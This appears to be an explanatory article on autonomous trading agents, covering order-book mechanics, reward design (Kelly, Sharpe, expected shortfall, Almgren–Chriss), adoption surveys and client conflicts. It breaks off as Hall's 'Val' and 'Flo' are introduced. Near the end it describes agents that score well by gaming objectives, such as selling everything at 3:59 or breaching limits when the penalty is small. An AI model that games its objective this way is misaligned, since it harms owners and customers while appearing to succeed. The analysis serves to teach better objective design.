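# Autonomous trading agents: choosing their objectives, the strategies nobody intended, and oversight

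## What is an automated trading agent, and how much does it decide for itself?

An automated trading agent is software that pursues an objective by choosing its own orders in a financial market or its own split of a portfolio among assets. The objective is the quantity its makers built, trained or instructed it to maximize, such as profit over a month or the saving on a large purchase of shares. Automated trading is much older than such agents. Advisor Perspectives (2026) notes that high-speed programs have long dominated the markets in stocks, futures and foreign exchange, but that they follow hard rules that people wrote and can read. An agent instead works out for itself how to reach the goal it is given.

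Some agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. Others are built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which reads written information and instructions and places orders through software tools. In both cases, the owner sets the objective but may discover the agent's strategy only by watching it trade.

### One order in an order book

Most stock exchanges bring buyers and sellers together through an order book, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Each standing offer is a limit order, such as "buy 150 shares at 9.99 dollars or less". Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

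| Shares buyers want | Price ($) | Shares sellers offer |
|---:|:---:|:---|
| | 10.04 | 300 |
| | 10.02 | 200 |
| | 10.01 | 100 |
| 150 | 9.99 | |
| 250 | 9.98 | |

A pension fund now sends an order to buy 400 shares at once, at whatever price it takes. The order uses up the 100 shares at 10.01 and the 200 at 10.02, then takes 100 of those at 10.04. The fund pays $4,009, which is $5 more than 400 shares would cost at the best displayed price, and the cheapest share left in the book costs 10.04. Price impact is how far a trader's own orders move the price against that trader. It grows with the size of the order, so large investors split their orders into pieces. If sellers refill the book at 10.01 after each purchase, four orders of 100 shares cost $4,004, but the price may instead rise between purchases.

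Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who quote both a buying and a selling price and earn the difference, or spread, between them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that high-frequency trading firms had taken over this business on most venues by the late 2000s. A market maker's main risk is trading with a customer who has information that the market price doesn't yet reflect. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 how the spread compensates market makers for this risk.

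Suppose the share will be worth either 9.90 or 10.10 tomorrow, with equal chances. One trader in ten has private information and knows which. The other nine are noise traders, who trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash for a house, and are equally likely to buy or sell. The probability that the next order is a purchase is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 if the share is worth 10.10, and 0.45 if it is worth 9.90. So a purchase raises the chance of the high value from 50% to 55%, and the expected value of the share to 10.01. A market maker who sells for less than 10.01 loses money on average. The same calculation for a sale gives 9.99, which explains the two-cent spread in the book above. With three informed traders in ten, the spread would be six cents.

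Albert Kyle's model, also from 1985, puts price impact into a formula. The market maker sees only y, the total of everybody's purchases minus sales, and sets the price at

p = p₀ + λy

where p₀ is the price beforehand and λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. If λ is a hundredth of a cent, net purchases of 300 shares lift the price by three cents. Lambda is high when insiders may know a great deal and noise traders trade little. An informed trader does best to buy gradually, with the noise traders' orders as camouflage.

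Price impact makes trading harder to learn from historical records. A program that buys 40,000 shares changes the prices it is trying to forecast, and other traders react to the purchase.

An orderly market is weak evidence that the software trading in it is sophisticated, because the trading rules produce much of the order. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment in which Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder let "zero-intelligence" programs bid at random, constrained only by a ban on loss-making trades. These markets captured nearly the same share of the gains from trade as markets with human traders. When the programs could also make loss-making trades, the result disappeared.

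### From fixed rules to agents

A fund that has to buy 40,000 shares before the market closes might use a fixed-rule algorithm that buys 5,000 every half hour for four hours. The rules can be far more elaborate, with conditions for the spread, the volume and the time of day, but somebody wrote each of them, and the same inputs give the same orders.

A predictive model adds a forecast, using patterns in past data to estimate, for example, whether the price will rise in the next ten minutes. A trader or another fixed rule separately determines what to do about the forecast. CFA Institute, the professional body for investment managers, distinguishes traditional analytics, which inform a decision, from agents, which evaluate, decide and act within constraints that the firm has set.

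A reinforcement-learning agent can trade without an explicit forecast. It observes the order book and chooses how many shares to buy now, having been trained to favour choices that lower the total cost. Its designers decide what it can observe, which actions it can take and how to score the outcome, but they leave the buying schedule to the agent.

A language-model agent can also decide whether to buy the shares at all. Its owner might tell it to "build a position in European utilities if the news supports it, and keep losses under 5%." The agent then reads headlines and company reports, keeps notes on its earlier trades, reasons in text and sends orders. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) describe this as a loop of perceiving, remembering, reasoning and executing, in which the market's response feeds into the next round. They reviewed 185 studies and found 80 systems that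 produce tradable actions and have had those actions tested in a backtest (a test on past data), a simulation, a benchmark or a live market. Only 47 of the 80 came with an explicit account of transaction costs, so for the rest a reader cannot tell how much of any profit would remain after the spread and the price impact.

A system's speed limits what it can do. When public news changes the value of a share, every standing offer in the order book is out of date, and the first trader to reach an offer can take it at the old price. Aldridge reports from London Stock Exchange data that these races last microseconds, so a language model that needs a second to read the headline cannot win them. But a firm can combine the two types of system by having a language model pick the shares and a simple, fast algorithm buy them.

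Allocation systems work more slowly and choose portfolio weights, the share of money in each asset. The familiar example is the robo-adviser, an online service that asks customers about their goals and tolerance for losses, assigns each a mix of funds, and trades to restore that mix when price changes shift it. If a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds drifts to 66% and 34%, the service sells stocks and buys bonds. Although this may feel automatic to the customer, the service mostly follows fixed rules.

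An automated portfolio manager counts as an agent here when it also chooses the target weights. JPMorgan has built experimental agents of this kind. According to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*, they use models from OpenAI and Anthropic to sort market conditions into regimes, such as stagflation or "risk-off", and then decide how to divide the money. The bank tested them on historical data and warned that such tests do not show how the agents would perform in live markets.

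### How an agent learns from a reward

Reinforcement learning turns the objective into a reward, a number the agent receives after each action. The agent becomes more likely to take actions that lead to higher reward. In Q-learning, a simple form of the method, the agent keeps updating its estimates of the long-run value of each action in each situation, called Q-values.

Imagine an agent that must buy 100 shares. It sees whether the spread is narrow (two cents) or wide (six cents), and it can buy now or wait a minute. Buying costs half the spread, so the reward per share is −1 cent when the spread is narrow and −3 when it is wide. The designer also charges half a cent for each minute of waiting. After every minute the spread is narrow or wide with equal chances, though nobody tells the agent so. After long training its table comes close to this:

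| Situation | Buy now | Wait |
|---|---:|---:|
| Narrow spread | −1 | −2 |
| Wide spread | −3 | −2 |

The agent picks the higher number in each row. It buys when the spread is narrow and waits when it is wide, although its code doesn't contain that rule.

The numbers come from many small corrections. After each step the agent applies

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

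Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. Let α be 0.1 and γ be 1, so that later rewards count in full. Suppose that early in training the entry for waiting under a wide spread is −3, and the best entry in the narrow row is already −1. The agent waits, pays half a cent, and the spread narrows. The new estimate of the value of waiting is −0.5 + (−1) = −1.5, which is 1.5 higher than the old one. The agent moves the entry a tenth of the way towards it, to −2.85. When the spread stays wide instead, the correction is less favourable. Over thousands of rounds the entry settles around −2.

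Two features of this toy example carry over to serious systems. First, the agent has to explore by sometimes trying an action that looks worse, or it will never discover that its estimate was wrong. Each experiment costs money in a live market, which is one reason developers train agents in simulators. Second, the plan the agent learns depends heavily on the reward. Without the half-cent charge for waiting, the best plan would be never to buy, because an agent that waits forever pays nothing.

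A real order book has far too many situations for a table, so developers usually instead use a neural network, which estimates values for situations the agent has not met before. Economists still use tables in their simulations, partly because a researcher can read them afterwards to see what the agent learned.

### Who lets agents trade in late 2026

The most informative count comes from a joint UK survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct. They published it on 26 October 2026 as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the survey's main figures. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about agents. The last column of the table below converts the percentages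 into approximate numbers of firms.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of full responses | Firms, roughly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Support decisions that people take | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act with conditional autonomy (a person must approve certain actions) | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

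A firm can appear in several rows. Agents are used for trading even less than the table suggests, since firms deploy them most widely for office productivity and coding. Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% of respondents expected to use agents for sensitive work, a survey category that includes carrying out trades, making payments and approving decisions about customers. Because that figure covers several tasks, the share for trades alone may be lower.

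These results warrant some caution because the top category contains about two firms, and one more would have raised it by half. The firms described themselves, and they include banks and insurers for which trading is a side business. The regulators presented the results as evidence about the participants and warned against close comparison with earlier rounds. The share of firms using some form of AI was 58% in 2022, 75% in 2024 and 86% in the latest round.

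Other counts only partly match the Bank's. Lyudvig (2026) reports in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of surveyed firms have generative AI in production. But according to CIO Dive, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. Much of the gap with the Bank's 2% probably comes from how "autonomy" is defined. If it covers any agent that can act within set rules, more than half of the UK firms with agents have autonomous ones too.

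The word "agent" causes a similar problem, because a firm that takes it to mean a language model might leave other automated trading systems out of its answers. Banks have used software to time and place orders for years, and some of it learns. The AI Check In, a newsletter and so a weak source, describes execution systems that adjust positions without real-time human input and says most banks still govern them as advisory tools. It also mentions that RBC Capital Markets, a Canadian investment bank, uses reinforcement learning.

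The Financial Times reported on 13 November 2026 that the banks JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs and the hedge funds Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese-language summary in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). People at these firms probably choose what to trade and write the rules for the rest, since so much of the market runs on algorithms that a person could hardly approve every order. How much this control achieves depends partly on how well firms understand their AI systems. In the UK survey, according to the same summary, only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

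Inside these funds, agents do research. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that some investment teams at Citadel have built AI versions of themselves that investigate questions independently. The firm encourages its fundamental investors to test ideas with AI, but not to let it form the investment thesis. A partner at Bridgewater called the security and operational risks of autonomous agents an unresolved challenge. Robinson (2026), in *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases*, reports that Two Sigma, another quantitative investment firm, has a system that automatically tracks who owns each agent and which tools it can access.

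Traders told the trade publication Risk.net that agentic traders were "a long way off", citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). They have an interest in saying so, since their own jobs are at stake. Another Risk.net article, *AI could shrink trader roles*, quotes a speaker who expects firms to ask soon whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for firms that want to deploy agents.

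Private customers can already give AI agents more freedom to trade than the big funds say they do. Robinhood, a US retail broker, announced in May that AI agents could trade on a customer's behalf, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed in June with a service that connects a customer's own agent to their account, as PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests* reports. A survey of the agents that financial firms deploy themselves could easily miss agents like these.

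## What should a trading agent be told to maximise?

An owner who hands trading over to software needs a more exact objective than "make money", because the software must be able to choose between a steady gain of 5% and an even chance of gaining 30% or losing 15%. The right choice depends on how much the owner minds losses, over what period, and whose money is at stake. Finance has several standard formulas for weighing gains against risk. A developer can use one as the reward in reinforcement learning or put it into words for a language model.

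### Expected profit and the Kelly criterion

The simplest objective is expected profit, the average of all possible profits weighted by their probabilities. For a program that trades a fixed number of shares, Moody and Saffell, in *Reinforcement Learning for Trading*, write the profit from one period as

R = μ × [r_f + F_old × (r − r_f) − δ × |F_new − F_old|]

Here μ is the number of shares, r is the change in the share price, and r_f is what the same money would have earned in a safe asset. F is 1 when the program owns the shares, 0 when it is out of the market, and −1 when it is short, meaning it has sold borrowed shares and gains if the price falls. The last term subtracts a cost δ for each share traded.

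Maximising the expected total of R ignores risk. A guaranteed $10,000 and a 1% chance of $1 million have the same score. Written instructions often ignore risk too. For example, a prompt for a language-model trader in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) includes the line "Your goal is to maximize your total profit over all periods". Ignoring risk may be good enough for a firm that makes thousands of small, independent bets, because gains and losses largely average out, but it can ruin an agent that reinvests its winnings.

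Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and can make an even-money bet 20 times, with a 55% chance of winning each time. Every dollar staked returns $1.10 on average, so the agent maximises its expected wealth by staking everything on every bet. Its expected wealth after 20 bets is then $6,727. But a single loss leaves it with nothing, and the chance of winning all 20 bets is 0.55²⁰, or about 6 in a million. The average comes entirely from the rare cases in which the agent wins every bet and ends up with more than a billion dollars.

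Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth instead. If the agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth and wins with probability q, its long-run growth rate per bet is

G = q × log(1 + f) + (1 − q) × log(1 − f)

and the best fraction is f = 2q − 1. With q at 55%, the agent stakes 10%. Repeated bets multiply wealth, so their logarithms add up, and over many bets the average of those logarithms settles at its expected value. Kelly showed that a gambler who uses this fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who uses any other fixed fraction and stay ahead. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which rules out staking everything on any bet that could lose.

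The middle result in this example is 11 wins and 9 losses. The table compares it with the average.

| Stake on each bet | Average wealth after 20 bets | Wealth after 11 wins and 9 losses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | $1,105 | $1,078 |
| 10% (Kelly) | $1,220 | $1,105 |
| 20% | $1,486 | $997 |
| 50% | $2,653 | $169 |
| 100% | $6,727 | $0 |

The average result keeps rising with the stake, but the median result peaks at a stake of 10%. Staking twice the Kelly fraction removes almost all the growth, so the method is sensitive to forecast errors. If the true chance of winning is 52.5% but the agent believes it is 55%, it will stake 10%, which is twice what it should.

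In this example, an agent that bets the correct Kelly amount is still behind after 20 bets about 41% of the time. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each bet with an average profit of 14% on the stake. From a start of $1,000, the median run ended with $17,269 and 166 runs passed $100,000, but one finished with $18. Betting half the Kelly amount cut the median to $8,043 and raised the worst result to $145. The share of runs that failed to make a profit also fell, from 13% to about 5%.

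The economist Samuelson objected that the logarithm expresses only one attitude to risk, and that someone with a different attitude should maximise something else. Ziemba, who advocates Kelly betting, accepts this. Kelly also gave a case in which expected profit is the right objective. A gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. So a developer choosing between the two formulas needs to know whether the agent's profits stay in its account.

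### Variance and the Sharpe ratio

Most fund managers deal with risk by subtracting a penalty for it:

expected return − λ × variance of return

Variance is the average squared distance of returns from their mean, and λ is the weight of the penalty (unrelated to Kyle's λ for price impact). A portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10% has a variance of 0.01, while a riskier one with 9% and 20% has a variance of 0.04. At λ = 1 both score 0.05 (0.06 − 0.01 and 0.09 − 0.04). The first portfolio scores higher if λ is above 1, and the riskier one does if λ is below 1.

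Harry Markowitz built portfolio theory on this trade-off in 1952. The variance of a whole portfolio also depends on how its assets move together, so the formula rewards diversification. But it counts an unexpectedly large gain as risk, just like a loss, and it doesn't distinguish frequent moderate losses from rare ruinous ones. A coin flip that gains or loses 10% has about the same mean and variance as a strategy that gains 1% in 99 periods out of 100 and loses nearly everything in the other.

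The Sharpe ratio divides instead of subtracting:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

Part of the Sharpe ratio's appeal is that it needs no λ. Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation*, chose it because it let them adjust for risk without naming a minimum return or a maximum risk. But the ratio can't be used to decide how much to bet. An agent that borrows to double its position doubles both the excess return and the standard deviation, so the ratio doesn't change, and somebody has to set the size separately.

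The ratio is also awkward as a reward. It describes a whole month or year of trading, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent needs a number after every step. Moody and Saffell's solution, the differential Sharpe ratio, estimates how much the latest return has raised or lowered the ratio. It keeps two running averages, A for returns and B for squared returns, and updates both after each period:

A_new = A + η × (R − A)

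B_new = B + η × (R² − B)

The parameter η sets how quickly old returns fade. The reward for the latest return R is

D = [B × (R − A) − ½ × A × (R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

Take an agent whose returns have averaged 1% with a standard deviation of 2%. In percentage units A is 1 and B is 5, and the rewards come out as follows:

| Latest return | −3% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
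| Reward D | −2.75 | −0.31 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.31 |

The reward peaks at a return of 5% and then falls. A 10% gain gives the agent the same reward as no gain, because the jump in volatility outweighs the profit. *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent* (2022) calls the Sharpe ratio's penalty on unusually large returns undesirable. One remedy is to count only negative returns as risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) includes a step-by-step reward of this kind among its alternatives, along with log return and the differential Sharpe ratio.

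Moody and Saffell tested their reward by having an agent choose each month between US shares and Treasury bills from 1970 to 1994, retraining it every year on the previous 20 years of data. With a trading cost of 0.5%, the agent reached an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.83. Holding shares throughout gave 0.34, and a Q-learning agent, which traded much more often, got 0.63. Much of both agents' lead over holding shares came from a few decisions, such as avoiding the falls of 1974 and 1987, so the 25 years of monthly results are weaker evidence than they appear.

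Later work has made it possible to train on the exact ratio. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents trained this way clearly beat agents trained on the differential version in the years used for training. The agents still over-fitted, learning peculiarities of those years that did not carry over to others.

Some developers train an agent on one quantity and judge it on another. *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (2020) names the Sharpe ratio as the core objective but rewards the agent for daily returns, on the grounds that the two are close. They are close when the available strategies carry similar risks. Sood and colleagues found mismatched objectives in earlier comparisons of learning agents with conventional portfolio methods, where, for example, one side maximised daily returns and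 the other minimised risk. They gave both sides the same objective. Without a shared objective, readers can learn little about the methods from a comparison.

### Expected shortfall

An owner who worries mainly about disasters can penalise those directly. Value at risk is the loss at the edge of the worst cases, for instance the loss that an agent exceeds on only 5% of days. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the days beyond that edge:

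ES = E[loss | loss ≥ value at risk]

Over 100 equally likely days, one strategy loses $10,000 on each of its five worst days. Another loses $500,000 on its worst day and $9,000 on each of the next four. The second looks slightly safer by value at risk, which here is the fifth-worst loss. But its expected shortfall, the average of those five losses, is $107,200, compared with $10,000 for the first.

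The agent can then maximise expected profit minus λ times expected shortfall, or maximise profit while keeping the shortfall under a ceiling. Neither objective penalises volatility on ordinary days. The larger difficulty is the lack of data on extreme losses. A year has about 250 trading days, so only two or three fall in the worst 1%, and an agent trained on calm years gets an estimate that includes no crash. The next section covers how agents come to exploit such gaps.

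### Buying, selling and making markets

Some agents don't decide what to own. A fund manager has already decided to sell, say, 30,000 shares, and the agent's job is to sell them well. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, gave this job its standard objective:

minimise E + λV

E is the expected cost of the sale compared with the price at the start, and V is the variance of that cost. (The term "expected shortfall" here means E, not the average of the worst losses.) Selling fast raises E because it pushes the price down, while selling slowly raises V because the unsold shares stay exposed to price changes.

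A version with two rounds of selling shows the trade-off. Selling n shares costs n²/1,000,000 dollars in price impact, the price moves between the rounds with a standard deviation of ten cents, and λ is 0.0001.

| Sold first | Sold second | Expected cost | Standard deviation | E + λV |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15,000 | 15,000 | $450 | $1,500 | 675 |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | $500 | $1,000 | 600 |
| 30,000 | 0 | $900 | $0 | 900 |

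Selling equal amounts has the lowest expected cost, but with this λ the agent sells two thirds of the shares first. This raises the expected cost by $50 and cuts the uncertainty by a third. Almgren and Chriss show that such a trade-off is always available near the cheapest schedule, where a small change adds almost nothing to the expected cost and noticeably reduces the variance. Their basic model assumes that nobody can predict the direction of the price, and the objective ignores the sale's effect on everyone else in the market.

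A market maker has a different problem. If its customers sell more than they buy, it ends up with an inventory of shares that may lose value. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, have the agent maximise

E[−exp(−a × final wealth)]

where a measures aversion to risk. This function flattens out as wealth grows, so an extra dollar of profit counts for less than an extra dollar of loss. For an agent that holds q shares at price s until the closing time T, maximising it amounts to maximising

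cash + q × s − ½ × a × σ² × q² × (T − t)

where σ is the volatility of the price and T − t the time left. The last term is a penalty on inventory. It grows with the square of the position, so ten shares cost a hundred times as much as one, and a short position costs as much as a long one.

The penalty changes the agent's quotes by changing its valuation of a share to s − q × a × σ² × (T − t). Avellaneda and Stoikov's simulation uses a share price of $100, σ = 2 and a = 0.1. With one unit of time left and no inventory, the agent bids about $99.15 and offers to sell at about $100.85. If it holds two shares, its valuation drops to $99.20 and both quotes fall by 80 cents. Customers are then more likely to buy from it than to sell to it, so its inventory shrinks.

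Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this agent with one that used the same average spread but kept its quotes centred on the market price whatever it held. Over 1,000 simulated runs, the simpler agent earned more on average, but its results varied more. The penalty therefore reduces risk at the expense of some profit. The model leaves out customers with private information, who were the only reason for the spread in the Glosten and Milgrom example.

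### Horizon and trading costs

Two agents with the same formula can still learn opposite strategies if they count profits over different periods. In reinforcement learning the usual objective is the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Imagine a strategy that earns $1 an hour for 500 hours and then loses $1,000. Over the whole period it loses $500. With γ at 0.99, which sounds patient, the agent values the hourly gains at about $99 and the distant loss at less than $7, so the strategy scores well. Over hourly steps a factor of 0.99 gives the agent an effective horizon of about 100 hours.

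A fixed end date also distorts the objective. In the market-making formula above, the inventory penalty shrinks to zero as closing time approaches, because the model assumes that the agent can sell its remaining inventory at the market price. A real agent with this objective might carry a large position into the close and then have to sell it into a thin order book. Avellaneda and Stoikov also give a version without an end date, where an extra parameter acts as an upper bound on inventory.

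The reward should include trading costs. At the 0.5% that Moody and Saffell charged, switching from fully long to fully short costs 1% of the position, so the agent should switch only when it forecasts a gain larger than that. If the reward omits the charge, the agent will switch on the slightest forecast. The agent must also be able to observe its current position, because the cost of a trade depends on that position. Sood and colleagues at JPMorgan assumed free and immediate trading when they trained their portfolio agent, so their backtest is limited evidence of what the agent would earn in a live account.

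The exchange sets some of these costs. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) argues that for a learning agent the market is both the environment and the source of the reward, so whoever designs the market's rules also designs part of the objective. An exchange that raises its fee per trade effectively changes the reward of every agent that trades there. The paper includes a small simulation with Claude, Anthropic's language model, in which designing the market and agents together produced a benefit. However, the benefit came from an interaction the researchers had not predicted, and the effect they had predicted did not appear, so the practical case for this approach is still weak.

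### Limits, penalties and the weight of a penalty

An owner who wants to keep an agent from borrowing can forbid it or charge for it. Sood and colleagues forbid it. Their agent produces a raw score z for each asset, and a function called softmax converts the scores into portfolio weights:

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (sum of exp(z) over all assets)

The portfolio weights are always positive and add up to one, so the agent cannot borrow or sell short, however large the reward for doing so. It can still put nearly the whole portfolio into one asset, because these constraints do not limit concentration.

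A penalty discourages a behaviour without ruling it out. If an agent loses 1,000 points of reward for exceeding a position limit but can gain 5,000 from the trade, it learns to exceed the limit. That may be what the owner intends for a soft target such as "try to stay near 60% stocks", but a penalty is a poor way to express a legal prohibition or the largest loss the firm could survive. Penalising cancelled orders to deter spoofing has the same problem.

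A hard ceiling on variance and a penalty for variance can give the same answer. Almgren and Chriss start from a ceiling and turn it into the penalty λV. For each ceiling that binds, some value of λ produces the same selling schedule. This equivalence requires a problem with a single smooth optimum and known price behaviour. If volatility doubles after training, an agent with a fixed λ may run more risk than the old ceiling allowed, whereas a ceiling enforced outside the agent stays in place.

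Penalties do have an advantage in training, because a penalty that rises as the agent nears a limit gives it feedback. If the simulator only trims an excessive order to the permitted size, the agent may never learn that it was near the limit. Developers can put a penalty in the reward and also enforce the limit in separate software that the agent can't change.

The owner must still choose the size of λ. Owners can rarely name it directly, because in the execution problem it is an amount of expected cost per squared dollar of variance, which is not an intuitive unit. Almgren and Chriss calculate the best schedule for a range of values and plot expected cost against variance, so that the owner can choose a point on the curve and read off its λ.

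They also let the owner choose a confidence level, such as 95%, and minimise the cost that the sale has a 95% chance of staying below. This is easier to explain to a client, but a trader who recalculates halfway through the sale will get a new plan, whereas a fixed λ would give the same one. In their basic model, an agent with a fixed λ sells a block ten times as large on the same timetable, because impact cost and variance both grow with the square of the size. An agent with a fixed confidence level sells the larger block more slowly.

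### A pilot with three rewards

In October 2026, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, reported a pilot that varied the reward and kept the trading environment the same. The agents traded one of three cryptocurrencies, AAVE, Ethereum Classic (ETC) or SUI, using hourly prices. Each hour an agent could sell, hold or buy, which moved its exposure e between 0, ½ and 1, where 1 means fully invested. All of them started from this reward:

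(e × next return − c × |change in e|) / recent volatility − λ × e (in crash hours only)

The researchers then adapted it to produce three types of trader:

- The "rational arbitrageur" paid extra penalties for volatility and for trading a lot.
- The "manipulator" received a bonus for every change in its exposure and had a short horizon.
- The "herd-follower" received a bonus of κ × (e − ½) when the price had been rising and the opposite when it had been falling, which paid it to follow the trend.

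An hour counted as stressed when the agent's own return was below −2%. Herd-followers had the most frequent stress, in short episodes. Manipulators had the fewest episodes, but theirs lasted longest. Arbitrageurs were between the two in frequency and had the most volatile returns and the steadiest Sharpe ratios.

This experiment neatly shows that changing only the reward can change the pattern of losses, but it proves very little else. The evaluation covered about 1,750 hours per asset, or ten weeks, and the researchers judged how long the stress lasted by looking at charts. They mention five training runs per configuration in one place and a single run in others. The three coins also don't amount to three independent tests, because their hourly returns had correlations of 0.64 to 0.73.

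On AAVE and SUI, the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing under one of the two learning methods. Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to the strong volatility penalty and don't consider it rational behaviour. The toy agent in the previous section would similarly wait forever if it weren't penalised for waiting.

The design also limits the conclusions. Each agent traded alone against recorded prices that its orders could not move, so the "manipulator" could not manipulate the market and was in effect a fast trader with a subsidy. The stress measure also depends on how much an agent has invested, because an agent with half its capital in the coin loses 2% only when the coin falls by 4%. Some of the differences may therefore reflect position size rather than other features of the strategies.

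A theoretical companion paper, *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026), shows how much could change once orders move prices. It proves that a simplified herd-follower's own stress can last at most two periods, because the agent sells half its position after each fall. The short episodes in the pilot may therefore come more from the permitted actions than from anything the agents learned. Across the market as a whole, however, herding prolongs price falls. When traders' orders move prices as much as typical news does, a run of falling prices lasts 6.3 periods on average if herd-followers dominate, and 1.2 if traders who bet against the last move dominate.

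Both markets have the same volatility, value at risk and expected shortfall in any single period. So an owner can't rely on a penalty on those measures to stop an agent from prolonging a crash, even if the penalty works perfectly for the owner's own account.

### The client's objective or the firm's

When a bank trades its own money, the agent's owner is also the one who gains or loses. When an allocation system manages a customer's savings, the owner and the customer both have a stake. The customer's side of the objective comes from the mandate, the agreement on how to invest the money. A retirement date sets the horizon, the customer's tolerance for losses sets λ, and a clause such as "no tobacco shares" sets a hard limit. The return to maximise is the customer's return after all fees.

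Maximising the firm's revenue can conflict with maximising the customer's return. Suppose two funds hold the same shares, but one charges 0.1% a year and the other 0.6%. On savings of $50,000, the firm collects $50 in the first year from the cheaper fund and $300 from the more expensive one. If the shares return 6% a year before fees, the customer has about $14,000 less after 20 years in the more expensive fund. An agent would pick that fund if it maximised revenue and the cheaper one if it maximised the customer's net return. If its reward mixes the two, the choice depends on a weight that the customer probably never sees.

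An objective can favour the firm's interest even if nobody writes "revenue" into it. For example, an app might learn which messages to send by counting how often customers trade afterwards. If the firm earns money on each trade, that count is a proxy for revenue, and the app may learn to send messages that make customers trade too much.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a rule on this problem on 26 July 2023. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to evaluate conflicts of interest in their use of predictive data analytics (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, Paul Hastings, 2025). The rule was meant to prevent firms from using such technology to influence investors in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investor (Vedder Price, *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*, 2025). It covered artificial intelligence only in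 dealings with investors, so an agent trading the firm's own money would have fallen outside its main concern.

The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade association, argued that the rule would impose broad and prescriptive burdens on the use of technology and could discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*. The concern about breadth has some merit, since even a simple program that recommends funds has to rank them somehow. But an objective function is also an unusually convenient place to look for a conflict of interest, because a firm can read its own reward formula more easily than it can inspect a human adviser's motives.

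The SEC announced on 12 June 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal, along with 13 others. According to its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the withdrawal took effect on 17 June and the SEC does not intend to issue a final rule. Any future attempt would have to begin with a new proposal. US advisers and brokers must still act in the interest of the retail customers they advise, under older duties that the withdrawal left in place.

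To test whose objective its system pursues, a firm can change the payment it receives from a fund provider, keep the customer's details and costs the same, and check whether the recommended portfolio changes.

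## How can a trading agent meet its objective and still fail its owner?

An owner can choose an objective carefully and still lose money, because the agent maximises it only on the data and in the simulator that its developers supply. Jonathan Hall, a former trader and an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, distinguished two kinds of failure in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech on AI and financial stability. In model failure, the agent doesn't do what its owner asked, whereas in misspecification it does, but the request turns out to have been a mistake.

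Hall's example of model failure comes from image recognition. In 2014 researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, yet a neural network labelled it a gibbon with very high confidence. A trading agent might likewise switch from "buy" to "strong sell" after a tiny change in prices. Its manager would struggle to tell whether the agent had made an error or found a real pattern in the prices.

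If a misspecified objective requires only that an agent sell 30,000 shares by four o'clock, the agent could sell them all at 3:59 into a thin order book and get a perfect score. Testing is a weaker defence against misspecification than against model failure, because a test that uses the same objective will also give this agent a perfect score.

### Val and Flo

Hall imagined two future trading agents, both built to maximise return. "Val" estimates what an asset is worth from economic and company data, and buys when the price is below that estimate. "Flo" studies other traders, for example to find out who will soon have to sell, and trades on what they are likely to do.

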